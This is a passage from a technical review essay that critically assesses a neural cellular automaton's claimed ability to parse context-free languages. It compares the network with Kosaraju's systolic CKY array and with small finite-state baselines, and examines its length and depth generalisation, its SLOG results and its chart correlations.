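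The triangle can also represent the history of a single row. If each cell in a row combines its own state with that of its right-hand neighbour at every step, then after t steps the state of cell i depends on tokens i to i + t. Each moment in the row's history therefore corresponds to one level of the triangle. Choffrut and Culik (1984), in *On real-time cellular automata and trellis automata*, proved that such one-way rows are equivalent to trellis automata, and that rows whose cells exchange information in both directions can recognise strictly more languages in real time.

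Okhotin (2004), in *On the equivalence of linear conjunctive grammars and trellis automata*, identified the grammars that match these triangles. A conjunctive grammar is a context-free grammar with an additional symbol, &, for "and", so that a rule can require a string to fit several descriptions at once. It is linear if each description contains at most one category. The following grammar, a linear version of an example from Grente and Grandjean, generates the strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in that order:

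```
S → P & Q
P → a P    or   a M
M → b M c  or   b c
Q → Q c    or   N c
N → a N b  or   a b
```

P produces any number of a's followed by equal numbers of b's and c's. Q produces equal numbers of a's and b's followed by any number of c's. A string that fits both descriptions, such as aabbcc, must have the same number of each letter. No context-free grammar generates the language of such strings, but a triangle of very simple cells can recognise it.

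*Descriptive complexity for minimal time of cellular automata* (2019) gives a normal form for these grammars that shows the reason for the match. Every condition in a rule removes one token from one end of the span. For example, the rule A → sB & Ct applies to a span if it consists of s followed by a B and also of a C followed by t. The cell for A takes its input from exactly the cells for those two shorter spans. But linear rules cannot join two phrases of arbitrary length, and these triangles cannot recognise some context-free languages.

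Matched brackets are not. Each cell needs to record only two yes-or-no facts about its span. One is whether it contains a stray closer, meaning a closing bracket with no partner inside the span, and the other is whether it contains a stray opener, an opening bracket with no partner inside the span. The rule for updating them is as follows:

- A span has a stray closer if the span without its last token has one. It also has one if its last token is a closing bracket and the span without that token has no stray opener to pair with it.
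- A span has a stray opener if the span without its first token has one. It also has one if its first token is an opening bracket and the span without that token has no stray closer to pair with it.

For example, removing the last token of `(())` leaves `(()`, which has a stray opener for the last bracket to pair with and no stray closer. Removing the first token leaves `())`, which has a stray closer for the first bracket to pair with and no stray opener. The whole string therefore has no stray brackets and is balanced. The rule is correct at any depth, although no cell counts anything.

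The rule extends to Wei's arithmetic expressions if each cell also stores whether every pair of adjacent tokens in its span is permitted. For example, "id +" is permitted but "+ ×" is not. A span is a legal expression if it is balanced, contains only permitted pairs, and has permitted tokens at both ends. So an exact local recogniser for Wei's language exists for every length and nesting depth. It identifies all the spans marked E in the chart without trying any split points. Like the counter for bracketed arithmetic, it treats addition and multiplication alike.

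This recogniser also settles on the right answer from any starting state. The cells for single tokens depend only on the tokens, the cells for two tokens depend only on those below them, and so on up to the top. If all the cells update together, the whole triangle is correct after at most n steps. Updating them in a random order takes longer but gives the same result.

### Kosaraju's array

For context-free languages in general, a cell does have to consider split points. In 1975 S. Rao Kosaraju published a way to do this with local links only. *An Efficient All-Parses Systolic Algorithm for General Context-Free Parsing* (Ibarra and Palis, 1988) summarises his result. For a string of length n, a two-dimensional array of n² finite-state cells can carry out CKY recognition in time proportional to n. The cells are finite-state in the sense that how much each must store depends only on the grammar,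 not on the length of the string.

Langlois (1988) explains in *Parallel Parsing of Context-Free Languages on an Array of Processors* that the array needs only the triangular half of the grid, or (n² + n)/2 cells. Each cell represents one span and is linked to its neighbours in the same row and column. For every split point k, the cell for (i, j) needs the entry for (i, k) from its row and the entry for (k+1, j) from its column. The difficulty is that the farthest entry in the row pairs with the nearest in the column, and vice versa.

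Kosaraju solves this by moving the entries at two speeds. Each row and column has a fast belt, which carries an entry one cell per clock beat, and a slow belt, which takes two beats per cell. A finished entry starts on the fast belt and switches to the slow one once it has travelled as far from its own cell as that cell is from the diagonal. Entries for short spans therefore leave early and travel mostly on the slow belt, while entries for long spans leave late and travel fast.

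A cell at distance d from the diagonal has a span of d + 1 tokens. An entry from distance e reaches it at beat d + e if the entry is still on the fast belt, and at beat 2d − e − 1 if it is on the slow one. The distances of the two parts of a span add up to d − 1, so their entries arrive at the same beat. The cell has received every pair by beat 2d − 1 and releases its own entry at beat 2d.

Ibarra and Palis give a grammar and a four-token string, abaa, that one can follow through this array. The rules are:

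```
S → A A   or   A B
A → A C   or   C B   or   a
B → B C   or   b
C → C C   or   a
```

With the tokens numbered from 1, as in their paper, the entries form as follows:

| Beat | Cells at work | Pairs that meet | Resulting entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1,1), (2,2), (3,3), (4,4) | none | {A, C}, {B}, {A, C}, {A, C} |
| 1 | (1,2), (2,3), (3,4) | the two tokens of each span | {S, A}, {B}, {S, A, C} |
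| 3 | (1,3), (2,4) | both splits of each span | {S, A}, {B} |
| 4 | (1,4) | (1,2) with (3,4) | {S, A} so far |
| 5 | (1,4) | (1,1) with (2,4), and (1,3) with (4,4) | {S, A} |

The entry for the first token leaves at beat 0 and moves slowly along the top row, reaching the corner cell (1,4) at beat 5. The entry for the last three tokens leaves cell (2,4) at beat 4 and has only one cell to cross, so it arrives at the same beat. The first token's A and the other three tokens' B satisfy the rule S → A B, so the corner's entry contains the start symbol S and the string is legal.

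The array that Ibarra and Palis themselves describe has a tighter restriction on input. The tokens enter one at a time through a single corner cell, so every other cell gets all its information about the string from its neighbours. Each row of the array handles all the spans of one length, one after another. The last cell in the row computes the entries, and the others hold the pairs it needs. To keep the links short, Ibarra and Palis fold the list of splits in the middle. For the whole of abaa, the third cell of the fourth row holds the splits after the first and third tokens, and the second cell holds the split after the second.

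Links with different delays make the two entries of each pair arrive at a cell together. The entry for the first token leaves the input corner at clock cycle 1 and reaches three further cells at cycles 3, 6 and 9. The entry for the last three tokens is ready at cycle 8 in the cell directly above the third of these, and moves down to it at cycle 9. The last cell of the row has the entry for the whole string at cycle 10. An end marker follows the tokens through the array, and the answer is available at cycle 11. For a string of n tokens, recognition takes 3n − 1 cycles.

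Locally connected cells can also recover parse trees. Langlois describes an array by Chang, Ibarra and Palis that runs the recognition process backwards to find the rules involved, and lays them out as a tree in a second triangle of cells. The array has finite-state cells and runs in linear time. Ibarra and Palis extended it to output all the trees of an ambiguous string, but this requires slightly larger cells, with memory that grows with the logarithm of the string's length n. The extended array takes 3n − 1 + m(6n − 3) cycles to output m trees, or 116 cycles for the five trees of abaa. In 1990 Palis and two colleagues extended the recognition result to tree adjoining grammars, which are slightly more powerful than context-free grammars. Their array also runs in linear time, but it has five dimensions and n⁵ finite-state cells.

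### Whose schedule is it?

These arrays undermine Wei's contrast between CKY and the trained network. Wei says CKY fills its chart in an order "globally choreographed by span length", and concludes that CKY is designed rather than emergent. In Kosaraju's array, nothing outside the cells imposes this order. Short spans come first because a cell has nothing to combine until the entries for shorter spans reach it. The cells also need no separate signal to start, because each value on a belt carries a flag that shows whether it is defined yet. The schedule belongs to the usual sequential program for CKY, which runs on one processor and so must visit the cells in some order.

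Kosaraju's array meets Wei's four conditions. Its cells are linked only to their neighbours, follow the same rule, need no outside algorithm to order their work, and update together. By Wei's test, the chart that forms in the array is therefore as emergent as the pattern in the trained network. One difference is that Kosaraju worked out the rule by hand, whereas gradient descent found Wei's rule from examples labelled only "legal" or "illegal". Learning is the new element in Wei's experiment, but none of the four conditions concerns it. The proofs show that suitable local rules exist, but not that training will find one.

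The trained network probably did not find Kosaraju's method either. For Wei's grammar, a straightforward version of Kosaraju's cell would store seven sets of categories: its own entry, one on each of two fast belts, and two on each of two slow belts. With 11 categories, that is 77 yes-or-no values. Wei's cells hold two numbers each, which is much closer to what the rule with stray brackets requires. So a grid that judges arithmetic expressions correctly need not contain a full CKY chart, even if it is laid out like one.

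### The number of cells must grow

All these proofs assume that the number of cells grows with the length of the string. A fixed set of finite-state cells is itself a finite-state machine, however the cells interact, because k cells with m states each have m^k possible states together. A 12 by 12 grid with four states per cell has more than 10^86 states, which is still a finite number. If such a grid reads its input one symbol at a time, the argument about loops in the opening brackets applies to it as to any other finite-state machine.

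Langlois shows how an array of fixed size can process a string that is too long for it, by working through the chart in tiles and saving intermediate results in auxiliary storage. The storage then has to grow instead of the number of processors.

Encoding an entire stack in the digits of a single continuous state would require unlimited precision, but a computer stores each number with a fixed number of digits. Wei's network, too, can therefore exceed finite-state power only because its grid grows with the string, while the rule stays fixed. The claim of expressive power thus applies to a family of grids, one for each length, and whether the trained rule works across that family has to be tested on longer and more deeply nested strings.

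### How local is Wei's network?

Wei describes the network as driven by purely local interaction. This is accurate for the cells' states, since each new state depends on a patch of 5 by 5 cells, whatever the length of the string. Information about the states therefore travels at most two cells per step, so longer strings need more steps.

The shared clock is not an objection either, because Wei's fourth condition requires simultaneous steps. Kosaraju's array has the same clock and relies on it, because an entry that arrived late would miss its partner. The rule with stray brackets shows that a recogniser can work without a shared clock. Updating Wei's cells at random times, as in *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, would be a simple test of whether the trained rule depends on the clock.

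Every recogniser needs an output cell. Here it is the readout corner, which applies the same rule as the other cells, although it looks like an exception to Wei's remark that the process has "no privileged position". Cells could identify this corner locally, since it is the only cell with no neighbour above it or to its right. Smith proved more generally, in the "Queen Bee Theorem", that any finite connected group of identical cells in the plane can single out exactly one member by local operations, even if they all start in the same state.

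The corner has a special role only in training. Gradient descent traces the error at the corner back through the cells and steps that contributed to it, and adjusts the weights that all cells share. Learning is therefore global. Wei's conditions apply only to running the trained network, so global training does not violate them, but it does limit the sense in which the order arises "without external coordination".

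The stopping rule conflicts somewhat with the third condition, which excludes external coordination. The network stops once the whole grid has settled, and checking this requires information from every cell at once. In the array of Ibarra and Palis, by contrast, the end marker triggers a halt signal that passes from neighbour to neighbour. The conflict is minor, because an observer could read the corner of Wei's grid after a number of steps fixed for each input length.

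Supplying tokens directly to whole rows and columns is a more serious problem. In a string of 100 tokens, each token reaches 199 cells at once, and a cell may receive tokens from opposite ends of the string. Wei's summary of the four conditions rules out direct communication across neighbourhoods, although one could argue that the network meets the condition of local connectivity because no cell receives more than a fixed number of tokens. In Kosaraju's array, each token enters only at its own cell on the diagonal.

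The difference affects how information reaches the corner. With a string of 1,000 tokens, the corner in Wei's network receives the tokens at both ends in the first step, while those in the middle cannot affect it before step 250. If each token entered only on the diagonal, the middle tokens would be the first to affect the corner, also at step 250, and those at the ends would need 500 steps. In the network as built, cell (i, j) receives tokens i and j directly, yet Wei explains the chart-like layout partly by the geometry of the grid, saying that (i, j) is the cell that influence from both tokens can reach along the shortest path.

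The direct supply also makes strings without brackets very easy to recognise. Every cell in row i receives tokens i − 2 to i + 2, so a cell in the last column can detect a forbidden pair such as "+ ×" among them and pass an error signal up the column to the corner. The last column could therefore recognise these strings as a one-dimensional automaton, without the rest of the grid.

A stricter design could replace the direct supply of tokens by starting each token on the diagonal and passing it from cell to cell along its row and column. Each cell would need some extra memory to hold two tokens. The direct supply therefore does not extend what such grids can recognise in principle, but it does make learning easier. Training the stricter version would show whether gradient descent can also train the grid to bring the pairs of tokens together.

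## Tests on longer and more deeply nested strings

Suitable local rules exist, but testing a network on strings absent from its training set is the only way to tell whether it learned one of them. These strings can recombine familiar words, put a familiar word in an unfamiliar role, or be longer or more deeply nested than any it was trained on. Wei's criterion of systematic productivity covers all of these cases and combines two ideas from a debate of the 1980s.

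### Productivity and systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that the neural networks of their day could not be models of the human mind. They based the argument on two properties of thought and language, productivity and systematicity. Productivity is the capacity to handle an unlimited number of sentences with finite means. Systematicity means that anyone who can understand some sentences can also understand certain others. Any native speaker who understands "John loves the girl", for example, also understands "the girl loves John". By contrast, someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that language is systematic because sentences have constituents. If "John" and "the girl"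 are phrases of the same type, a rule that allows one order also allows the other.

Productivity is an idealisation, since nobody utters infinitely many sentences, whereas systematicity can be observed in four-word sentences. A system could also have one without the other. Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, mentions a conjecture that early speakers formed new expressions by blending whole ones in inconsistent ways. If so, their language would have been productive but not systematic.

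Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, turned systematicity into a matter of degree, and he refined the definitions in 1994. Frank (2006), in *Learn more by training less*, illustrates them with a network trained on "boy sees girl" and "dog chases cat". If the network can also process "boy chases cat", it is weakly systematic, because each word is in a position it occupied in training. It is strongly systematic only if it can also process "girl sees boy", although "girl" was never a subject in training and "boy" was never an object. Hadley argues that even small children meet the stronger standard. A girl at the zoo who has heard the word "otter" only in "this is an otter" may soon say that this otter is chasing the other one.

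Hadley used the distinction to reassess a network that Mark St. John and James McClelland had trained on 1,750 of the 2,000 sentences in a miniature language with ten nouns and ten verbs. The network interpreted 97% of the remaining 250 sentences correctly. Each noun is the subject of 200 of the 2,000 sentences. For a noun never to have been a subject in training, all 200 of those sentences would have had to be among the 250 test sentences, which is practically impossible in a random draw. The test therefore measured only weak systematicity.

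Hadley's definitions concern single words. Borensztajn (2011), in *The neural basis of structure in language*, objects that speakers who understand "the brother of John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves the brother of John", so whole phrases must be interchangeable too. He also requires recursive systematicity, meaning that a longer phrase can replace a single word of the same class, and the replacement can be repeated inside the result. Recursive systematicity matters most for Wei's arithmetic, which has only one "noun", id. Since (id) is an expression that can stand wherever id can, ((id)) must be an expression too.

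### Long flat strings and short nested ones

Within the training range of 12 tokens, Wei's main network classified every test string correctly. Wei then tested it at greater lengths, up to 1,000 tokens, with 100 legal and 100 illegal strings at each length, and it still made no mistakes. The number of steps it needed to settle grew roughly in proportion to the length. Ten training runs from different random starting points gave similar results: at 500 tokens nine of the networks were perfect, and the tenth scored 93.3%. (The stated lengths are round, even numbers, whereas legal expressions have an odd number of tokens, so the legal strings must have been slightly shorter or longer.)

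All the legal strings in the length test were flat. On expressions that consist only of an id inside zero or more pairs of brackets, the same network is correct at depths 0 and 1 but fails from depth 2, the first depth at which one pair of brackets contains another. It correctly judges a sum of 500 terms but gets the five-token string ((id)) wrong. In Borensztajn's terms, this is a failure of recursive systematicity.

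Wei blames the training data, in which the great majority of legal expressions were flat. This imbalance came from Wei's sampler, which strongly favoured flat expressions, and not from the limit of 12 tokens. Within that limit, 63 legal expressions are flat, 497 have depth 1, and 600 have depth 2 or more, so a sampler that gave each the same chance would have drawn flat ones about 5% of the time. The accuracy figure weights each string by how often the sampler produces it, so a network could look perfect in its training range while failing on such a short string.

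When Wei increased the share of expressions with depths 2 to 4 to about 30% of the training samples, the same design reached depth 10 on pure nests and depth 7 on strings that mix nesting with length. This is much better evidence of generalisation, because depth 10 is more than twice the depth the network had trained on. But there is only one legal pure nest at each depth, so the result for depths 0 to 10 covers eleven strings. Wei describes the illegal strings in the length test but mentions none in the depth tests. A network that accepted any number of opening brackets, an id and any number of closing brackets would get all eleven right without matching any brackets. The mixed strings are harder to get right by such a shortcut, but without illegal strings they can't rule out a similar one.

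The extra nested training came at a price. Wei reports that under a single set of weights, better performance on depth means worse performance on length, and the reverse. The same happened with a Transformer, the attention-based type of network behind today's large language models. Wei trained four sizes of Transformer on the same task:

| Network | Parameters | Long strings (50% is chance) | Deepest correct pure nest |
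|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 18,658 | 100% up to 1,000 tokens | 1 |
| Grid, extra nested training | 18,658 | Worse, no figures given | 10 |
| Three smaller Transformers | 9,121 to 58,401 | Near chance at 50 tokens | Not given |
| Largest Transformer | 165,953 | 100% up to 1,000 tokens | 1 |
| Largest Transformer, extra nested training | 165,953 | 74.5% at 100 tokens, 82% at 500, 75% at 1,000 | 7 |

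All four Transformers were perfect on strings of up to 12 tokens. On slightly longer strings, accuracy dropped sharply for the three smaller ones, even the one with three times as many parameters as the grid. The largest had about nine times as many parameters as the grid and, like the grid, made no mistakes on flat strings of 1,000 tokens but scored 0% on ((id)).

The grid needs fewer parameters to extend to longer strings, but Wei does not claim that it can do anything a Transformer cannot. Wei concludes that the limit on nesting depth comes from the training procedure, since both designs share that limit. That seems right. Perfect accuracy at 1,000 tokens is also not a sign of local processing, because a network that pools information from the whole string at a few positions achieved it too.

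### A machine with 23 states

Wei concludes that the network has gone "past the boundary of any finite-state machine in the length direction", but the printed grammar does not support this. The five types of token can form 25 adjacent pairs, and only four of these occur in flat expressions: "id +", "id ×", "+ id" and "× id". A string is a legal flat expression exactly when it begins and ends with id and contains only these pairs. A finite-state machine can check this for a string of any length by looking at two adjacent tokens at a time.

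The three-state machine for flat arithmetic would therefore score 100% on the length test. It accepts every legal string in the test, because all of them are flat, and it never accepts an illegal string. Its score would be the same on strings of a million tokens.

One of Wei's own results suggests that the long strings were easier than those in the training range. The smallest version of the grid, with 1,210 parameters, scored 97.4% in the training range and 100% at 500 tokens. A version with 4,722 parameters scored 99.6% and 100%. If length were the main difficulty, scores would probably be lower on the longer strings.

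Brackets require more states, but not many: two live states for each level, or 2(k + 1) for depths up to k, plus a reject state. On ((id)) such a machine goes through the following states:

| Token read | Brackets open | Due next |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | operand |
| ( | 1 | operand |
| ( | 2 | operand |
| id | 2 | operator |
| ) | 1 | operator |
| ) | 0 | operator |

It ends with no open brackets and an operator due, so it accepts. For depth 10 the formula gives 22 live states, or 23 in all. This machine handles the whole training range, flat strings of any length, pure nests up to depth 10, and mixed strings up to depth 7. It also has no trade-off between length and depth, so it does better on Wei's tests than any single network in the study.

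The operators do not make the task harder, because precedence never affects whether a string belongs to the language. A network would have to make the same decisions if the grammar had no multiplication.

To judge expressive power, a score of 100% should be compared with the smallest finite-state machine that passes the test, rather than with the 50% that guessing would achieve. Frank used a similar kind of baseline in his work on word prediction. He set the zero point of his scale at the score of an imaginary network that has mastered all the training sentences but, faced with a new one, predicts from the current word alone, so a network must generalise to score above zero. For the main grid, with its flat strings and nests of depth 1, the smallest finite-state machine that passes has five states.

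### Competence and resources

No finite list of correct answers can prove that a system is more powerful than a finite-state machine, because some finite-state machine could give the same answers. The same is true of people, who get lost after a few levels of centre embedding (clauses placed in the middle of other clauses). If we still credit people with a grammar that has no limit on depth, it seems unfair to hold a network to a stricter standard.

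Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss what justifies this credit in the human case. They favour the view that people's limited performance comes from an unlimited competence working with limited resources, rather than from a limited capacity. Their reason is that people often do better with more time, more motivation or a pencil and paper, which affect memory and attention but not knowledge of the language. They also point to long sentences that are easy to follow, such as the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, with its dog that chased a cat that ate a rat. That example is weaker than it looks, because each clause simply follows the one before, and a finite-state machine can recognise strings of that form, as it can flat sums.

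They thought that neural networks could not separate competence from resources. Adding tape to a Turing machine leaves its program unchanged, but adding units to a network changes its connections, which are its program. Wei's grid is an exception because it grows with the string while its rule stays the same. Whenever it makes a mistake, one can therefore ask whether the rule or the resources caused it.

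The main network fails on ((id)) because its rule is wrong for nested brackets, not because it runs out of memory or time. The string takes up 25 cells, the network has up to 50 steps to settle, and the same rule works on grids with a million cells. It is still unclear what limits the network with extra nested training. One could give it more steps or more precise numbers and see whether it then handles mixed strings deeper than 7. If it did, the comparison with human memory limits would be much more convincing.

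Some finite tests are also more informative than others. Borensztajn borrows a point from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell about the series 1, 3, 5. The series fits the rule "add 2", but it also fits a rule that multiplies the nth number by 7 and subtracts 4ⁿ to get the next one, which would be −29 after 5. No finite set of examples determines how to continue, so a learner's continuation depends on its biases. Finding out which rule it has learned requires cases where the candidate rules give different answers.

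For bracketed arithmetic, one such case is id ) + ( id. It begins and ends with id, contains only permitted pairs, and has as many opening as closing brackets, but it is illegal because a bracket closes before any has opened. A network that checks pairs and compares totals would accept it. Moving a closing bracket earlier in a legal string can produce longer examples, as when (id) + ((id)) becomes (id)) + ((id). A more informative test would combine such strings with long, deeply nested legal ones whose depth rises and falls several times.

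Suppose a network trained to depth 4 passed this test at depth 100. This would not be a proof, because a machine with 203 states could also pass. But the training strings would have taken such a machine through only ten of its live states, and would have given it no information about what to do in the other 192. A rule that treats every level alike would be a far better explanation. The case for such a rule would be stronger still with two kinds of bracket, because the number of states then doubles with every level. Wei trained the grid on the two-bracket language, Dyck-2, but reports no tests on longer or deeper strings for it.

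### Why the rule carries over to long strings

Wei (2026) had argued in an earlier paper, *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, that networks fail on long inputs because of how they are built. A network should generalise to any length if information travels through it at a limited speed, the same rule applies everywhere and at all times, and its states settle on stable values so that small errors do not accumulate. A network of local cells built on these principles learned addition from 16-digit numbers and then added 1,000,000-digit numbers without a mistake. It also learned parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s.

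These results support the view that a shared local rule helps with length. But in both tasks, as in flat arithmetic, longer inputs take more work without increasing the amount to remember. Adding two numbers column by column requires remembering only whether to carry a 1, and parity requires remembering only whether the count so far is odd or even. With nested brackets, the amount to remember grows with depth, and there the local rule gave the main grid no advantage over the large Transformer.

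The paper on addition also sets a stricter standard than the later one on syntax. Wei argues that if a rule has no exceptions, a model that makes even occasional mistakes has learned something other than the rule. A child who understands addition does not occasionally get 2 + 2 wrong. By this standard, a network that fails on ((id)) has learned something that agrees with the grammar of arithmetic on most of the training strings, rather than the grammar itself. The criteria for syntactic processing do not lead to this conclusion because they do not require perfection, on the ground that people make mistakes too. This defence needs some care, because people also make mistakes in long sums, and Wei does not excuse networks for theirs.

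### Types and phrases in English sentences

Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, tested local cells on a task that can reveal how a system groups the parts of a string, which a yes-or-no answer cannot. The task comes from SLOG, a benchmark that Bingzhi Li and colleagues published in 2023. The system must translate English sentences into logical forms, which state who did what to whom. SLOG has 32,755 training examples and 17,000 test sentences, 1,000 for each of 17 kinds of new structure.

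Wei's network gives each word a grammatical type that encodes what the word combines with and on which side. For example, "chased" has the type (S\NP)/NP, which means that it takes a noun phrase on its right and then another on its left to form a sentence. A conventional program then computes the logical form from the types. The two measures agreed for all but 13 of the 17,000 sentences. Correct types therefore show that a system has recovered the structure, which the membership task did not require.

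Over ten training runs, Wei's network got 67.3% of the sentences right on average. The best earlier system, AM-Parser, scored 70.8%. It uses a neural network to choose a type for each word and hand-written rules to combine them. AM-Parser's results varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for Wei's network. On centre embedding, Wei's network was perfect up to depth 12, the greatest in the benchmark. AM-Parser scored 99.5% on depths 5 to 12, and three Transformer-based models without such hand-written rules scored zero.

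In one category, questions that contain modified noun phrases, the network scored 41.4% in every run. Wei sorted these 1,000 questions into ten patterns and found that the network got every question right in six of them and every question wrong in the other four. It was right on questions about the subject, such as "Who cleaned a cake beside a car?", and on passive questions. It failed on all active questions about an object, such as "What did a mouse award to a girl?", where the verb lacks a noun phrase that would normally follow it. The 41.4% score therefore reflected the share of questions that followed the six patterns, not partial learning of a construction.

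The network's accuracy also depended on which side of the verb the modifier was on. It was right every time when a prepositional phrase modified an indirect object and wrong every time when one modified the subject. With relative clauses, the scores were 100% and 4.7%. Wei attributes this to the training data, where modifiers always came after the verb. That may well be the cause, but in Borensztajn's example of the same situation, speakers who can use "the brother of John" after a verb can also use it before one. AM-Parser, whose rules ignore direction, got more than half of the subjects right with each kind of modifier.

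The network did much better with single words. On COGS, the benchmark SLOG was developed from, it made no errors in any of the 18 categories that test familiar words in new roles, including nouns that appear only as objects in training and as subjects in the test. This looks like strong systematicity in Hadley's sense. However, the network's word representations come from BERT, a language model that Google had trained on a large amount of text and that Wei left unchanged. These nouns presumably appeared as subjects many times in that text.

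BERT also complicates the claim of local processing, because it computes its output for each word from the whole sentence. Before the cells start updating, the system reduces that output to one of 32 codes. According to Wei, this removes the information about the rest of the sentence, but the choice of code can still depend on distant words. After that the processing is local, since each cell updates its state from its own current state and those of its two neighbours.

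An even more important difference from the arithmetic grid is that this network's training targets came from a parser. For each training sentence, a program derived the types from the correct logical form and combined them with the CKY algorithm. The network was trained to produce the types at the beginning and end of this parse. The combination rules that the cells learned were therefore already present in the targets, although nobody wrote them into the network. The results show that local cells can learn to parse from a parser's output and apply what they learn to much deeper nesting, but not that such processing arises from a single yes-or-no signal.

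Wei's account of the failures is not fully consistent. Wei says that the training data contain no relative clauses or questions of the relevant kind, but also that all relative clauses in the training data modify objects. The second statement is more plausible, because the network could hardly have learned to assign the special type for "that" in a relative clause without ever seeing it. Wei also attributes the 4.7% of correct answers to sentences in which the relative clause does not modify the main subject, but it does modify the main subject in the example given, "The girl that the duck broke hoped that a cake was burned". The division into patterns that always succeed and patterns that always fail is sound, but the position of the relative clause does not explain all of them.

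### Composition and length in other networks

The scores for the other systems come from the 2023 SLOG paper, and two of those systems are T5 (2020) and the first LLaMA (2023). Their scores of zero on deep centre embedding are weak evidence about current models.

Earlier tests had given similar results. In SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018, a network translates commands such as "jump twice and run" into sequences of actions. In one version, the training data include "jump" only on its own, and the network is then tested on "jump twice". Baroni concluded in 2019 that deep networks could make subtle grammatical generalisations but did not rely on systematic rules of the kind this test requires.

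In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) still find a gap between networks and people in compositional ability, but call it "smaller than ever before". They do not attribute the progress to new architectures alone, because networks trained from scratch on perfectly systematic data still often fail to generalise systematically. Meta-learning has helped more. In this method, a network practises on many small tasks with different rules and so becomes better at learning the rules of a new one. Even small networks trained this way have come close to people in how they combine familiar words in new contexts, and make some of the same mistakes.

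Griffiths and colleagues report that many standard networks still struggle with inputs longer than those in training. Better encodings of token position have helped substantially, and so has meta-learning on a suitable range of formal languages. They take these results as proof that neural networks can be productive to a considerable extent, at least in some situations. Meta-learning doesn't require a Transformer, so one could train a local rule on many small bracket languages and test whether it then needs less training on nested strings to learn another.

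## Measuring and disturbing the network's internal states

Wei's evidence for the internal organisation criterion comes from comparing the settled grid with a CKY chart and from disturbing the grid while the network runs. Accuracy on long or nested strings reveals little about how the network is organised internally.

### How closely the grid matches a chart

The comparison uses the first number in each cell, which lies between 0 and 1. In the chart, a span counts as 1 if it has an E mark and 0 otherwise. Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely the two sets of numbers follow each other. It is 1 if a rising straight line relates them perfectly, 0 if they have no linear relation, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Its square is the share of the variation in one set that a linear relation with the other accounts for.

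On id + id × id, Wei found a correlation of 0.71 for the main network, so the chart accounts for half of the variation. Wei reports the same correlation for 200 strings taken together. Ten networks trained from different random starting points averaged 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the main network matches the chart somewhat better than is typical. Untrained networks with random weights averaged −0.09. Training therefore produces a chart-like pattern, which Wei calls Proto-CKY.

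Wei also measured the variance of the numbers in the upper half of the grid, to find out whether the network develops a pattern on every task. The results for all six languages were:

| Language | Type | Variance | r with the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a's | Regular | 0.003 | – |
| a's followed by b's | Regular | 0.005 | – |
| One kind of bracket | Context-free | 0.101 | 0.22 |
| Two kinds of bracket | Context-free | 0.145 | 0.25 |
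| Arithmetic | Context-free | 0.191 | 0.71 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Context-free | 0.204 | 0.22 |

Numbers between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, which they reach when half are 0 and half are 1. The grids for the context-free languages therefore vary a great deal, while those for the regular languages hardly vary. Wei concludes that the pattern appears only on tasks that require hierarchical analysis and that it is aligned with grammatical structure, but both conclusions follow less directly than they seem to.

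### What the two end tokens already settle

In a legal flat expression, ids and operators alternate, so a span is itself a legal expression (an E) exactly when both of its end tokens are ids. The cell for a span receives those two tokens at every step, so it could compute its chart entry without any information from other cells. The update formula permits such a rule, because the weights can make the output independent of all states and neighbours, and high only when both tokens are ids.

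For id + id × id, the rule and the chart compare as follows:

| | 0: id | 1: + | 2: id | 3: × | 4: id |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: id | both | – | both | – | both |
| 1: + | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2: id | rule only | – | both | – | both |
| 3: × | – | – | – | – | – |
| 4: id | rule only | – | rule only | – | both |

On the diagonal and above it there are 15 cells, and the rule marks the same six as the chart, so r is exactly 1. Over all 25 cells, the rule marks nine and the chart still marks six, because a chart has no entries below the diagonal. The correlation is then:

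```
r = (25·6 − 9·6) / √( (9·16) · (6·19) ) = 96 / 128.1 ≈ 0.75
```

The same calculation gives 0.70 for flat expressions of 11 tokens, and the value approaches 0.65 as they get longer.

Wei's paper says that the variance was computed over the upper half but does not say whether the correlation, r, was too. The code is public, in the sead-nca collection on GitHub, so other researchers can check. Either way, a rule with no interaction between cells matches the chart on this string better than the trained network does. A correlation of 0.71 therefore does not show whether a network builds long spans out of short ones or each cell compares two tokens.

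Wei argues that the grid is not a copy of the CKY chart, since a copy would have a correlation close to 1. This argument also depends on which cells the calculation covered, because Wei observed that the lower half of the grid mirrors the upper half. If the calculation covered the whole grid, a perfect chart together with its mirror image would score only 0.75 on this string, and no symmetrical pattern could score above 0.82, so 0.71 would be close to the score of a copy. If it covered only the upper half, 0.71 is well below the score of a copy, and Wei's argument holds.

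This analysis concerns the measurement, not what the trained network does. The network cannot be using the end-token rule alone, because the corner cell would then accept "id id id" and every other string that begins and ends with an id. It must also have some way to detect errors in the middle, though for flat strings an error signal in the last column would be enough. Legal strings contain no errors, so the grid could still match the chart perfectly on them. A network with only finite-state power could therefore get the highest possible alignment score.

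One of Wei's observations suggests that the cells build on each other's results. In snapshots of the first five steps, the pattern appears to spread outwards from the shortest spans. Under the end-token rule, every cell would instead have its final value after one step. However, the snapshots do not show what a cell takes from its neighbours. Wei also noticed that cells in the same column tend to look alike, though less so in longer strings, and says that the principles behind the pattern are not yet understood.

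The correlations for the other languages are much lower, at 0.22 to 0.25, so the chart accounts for about 5% or 6% of the variation there. In the bracket languages, a span's end tokens don't determine its chart entry. In `(())`, for example, four spans begin with an opening bracket and end with a closing one, but only two of them are balanced. The grid therefore resembles the chart more closely in arithmetic, where the end tokens determine the entries for flat strings, than in the languages where the entries also depend on the tokens in between. The low figure for subject-verb agreement is harder to interpret because few parts of a short sentence are sentences themselves. The chart probably has very few marks, which makes r depend heavily on a handful of cells.

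### Better comparisons

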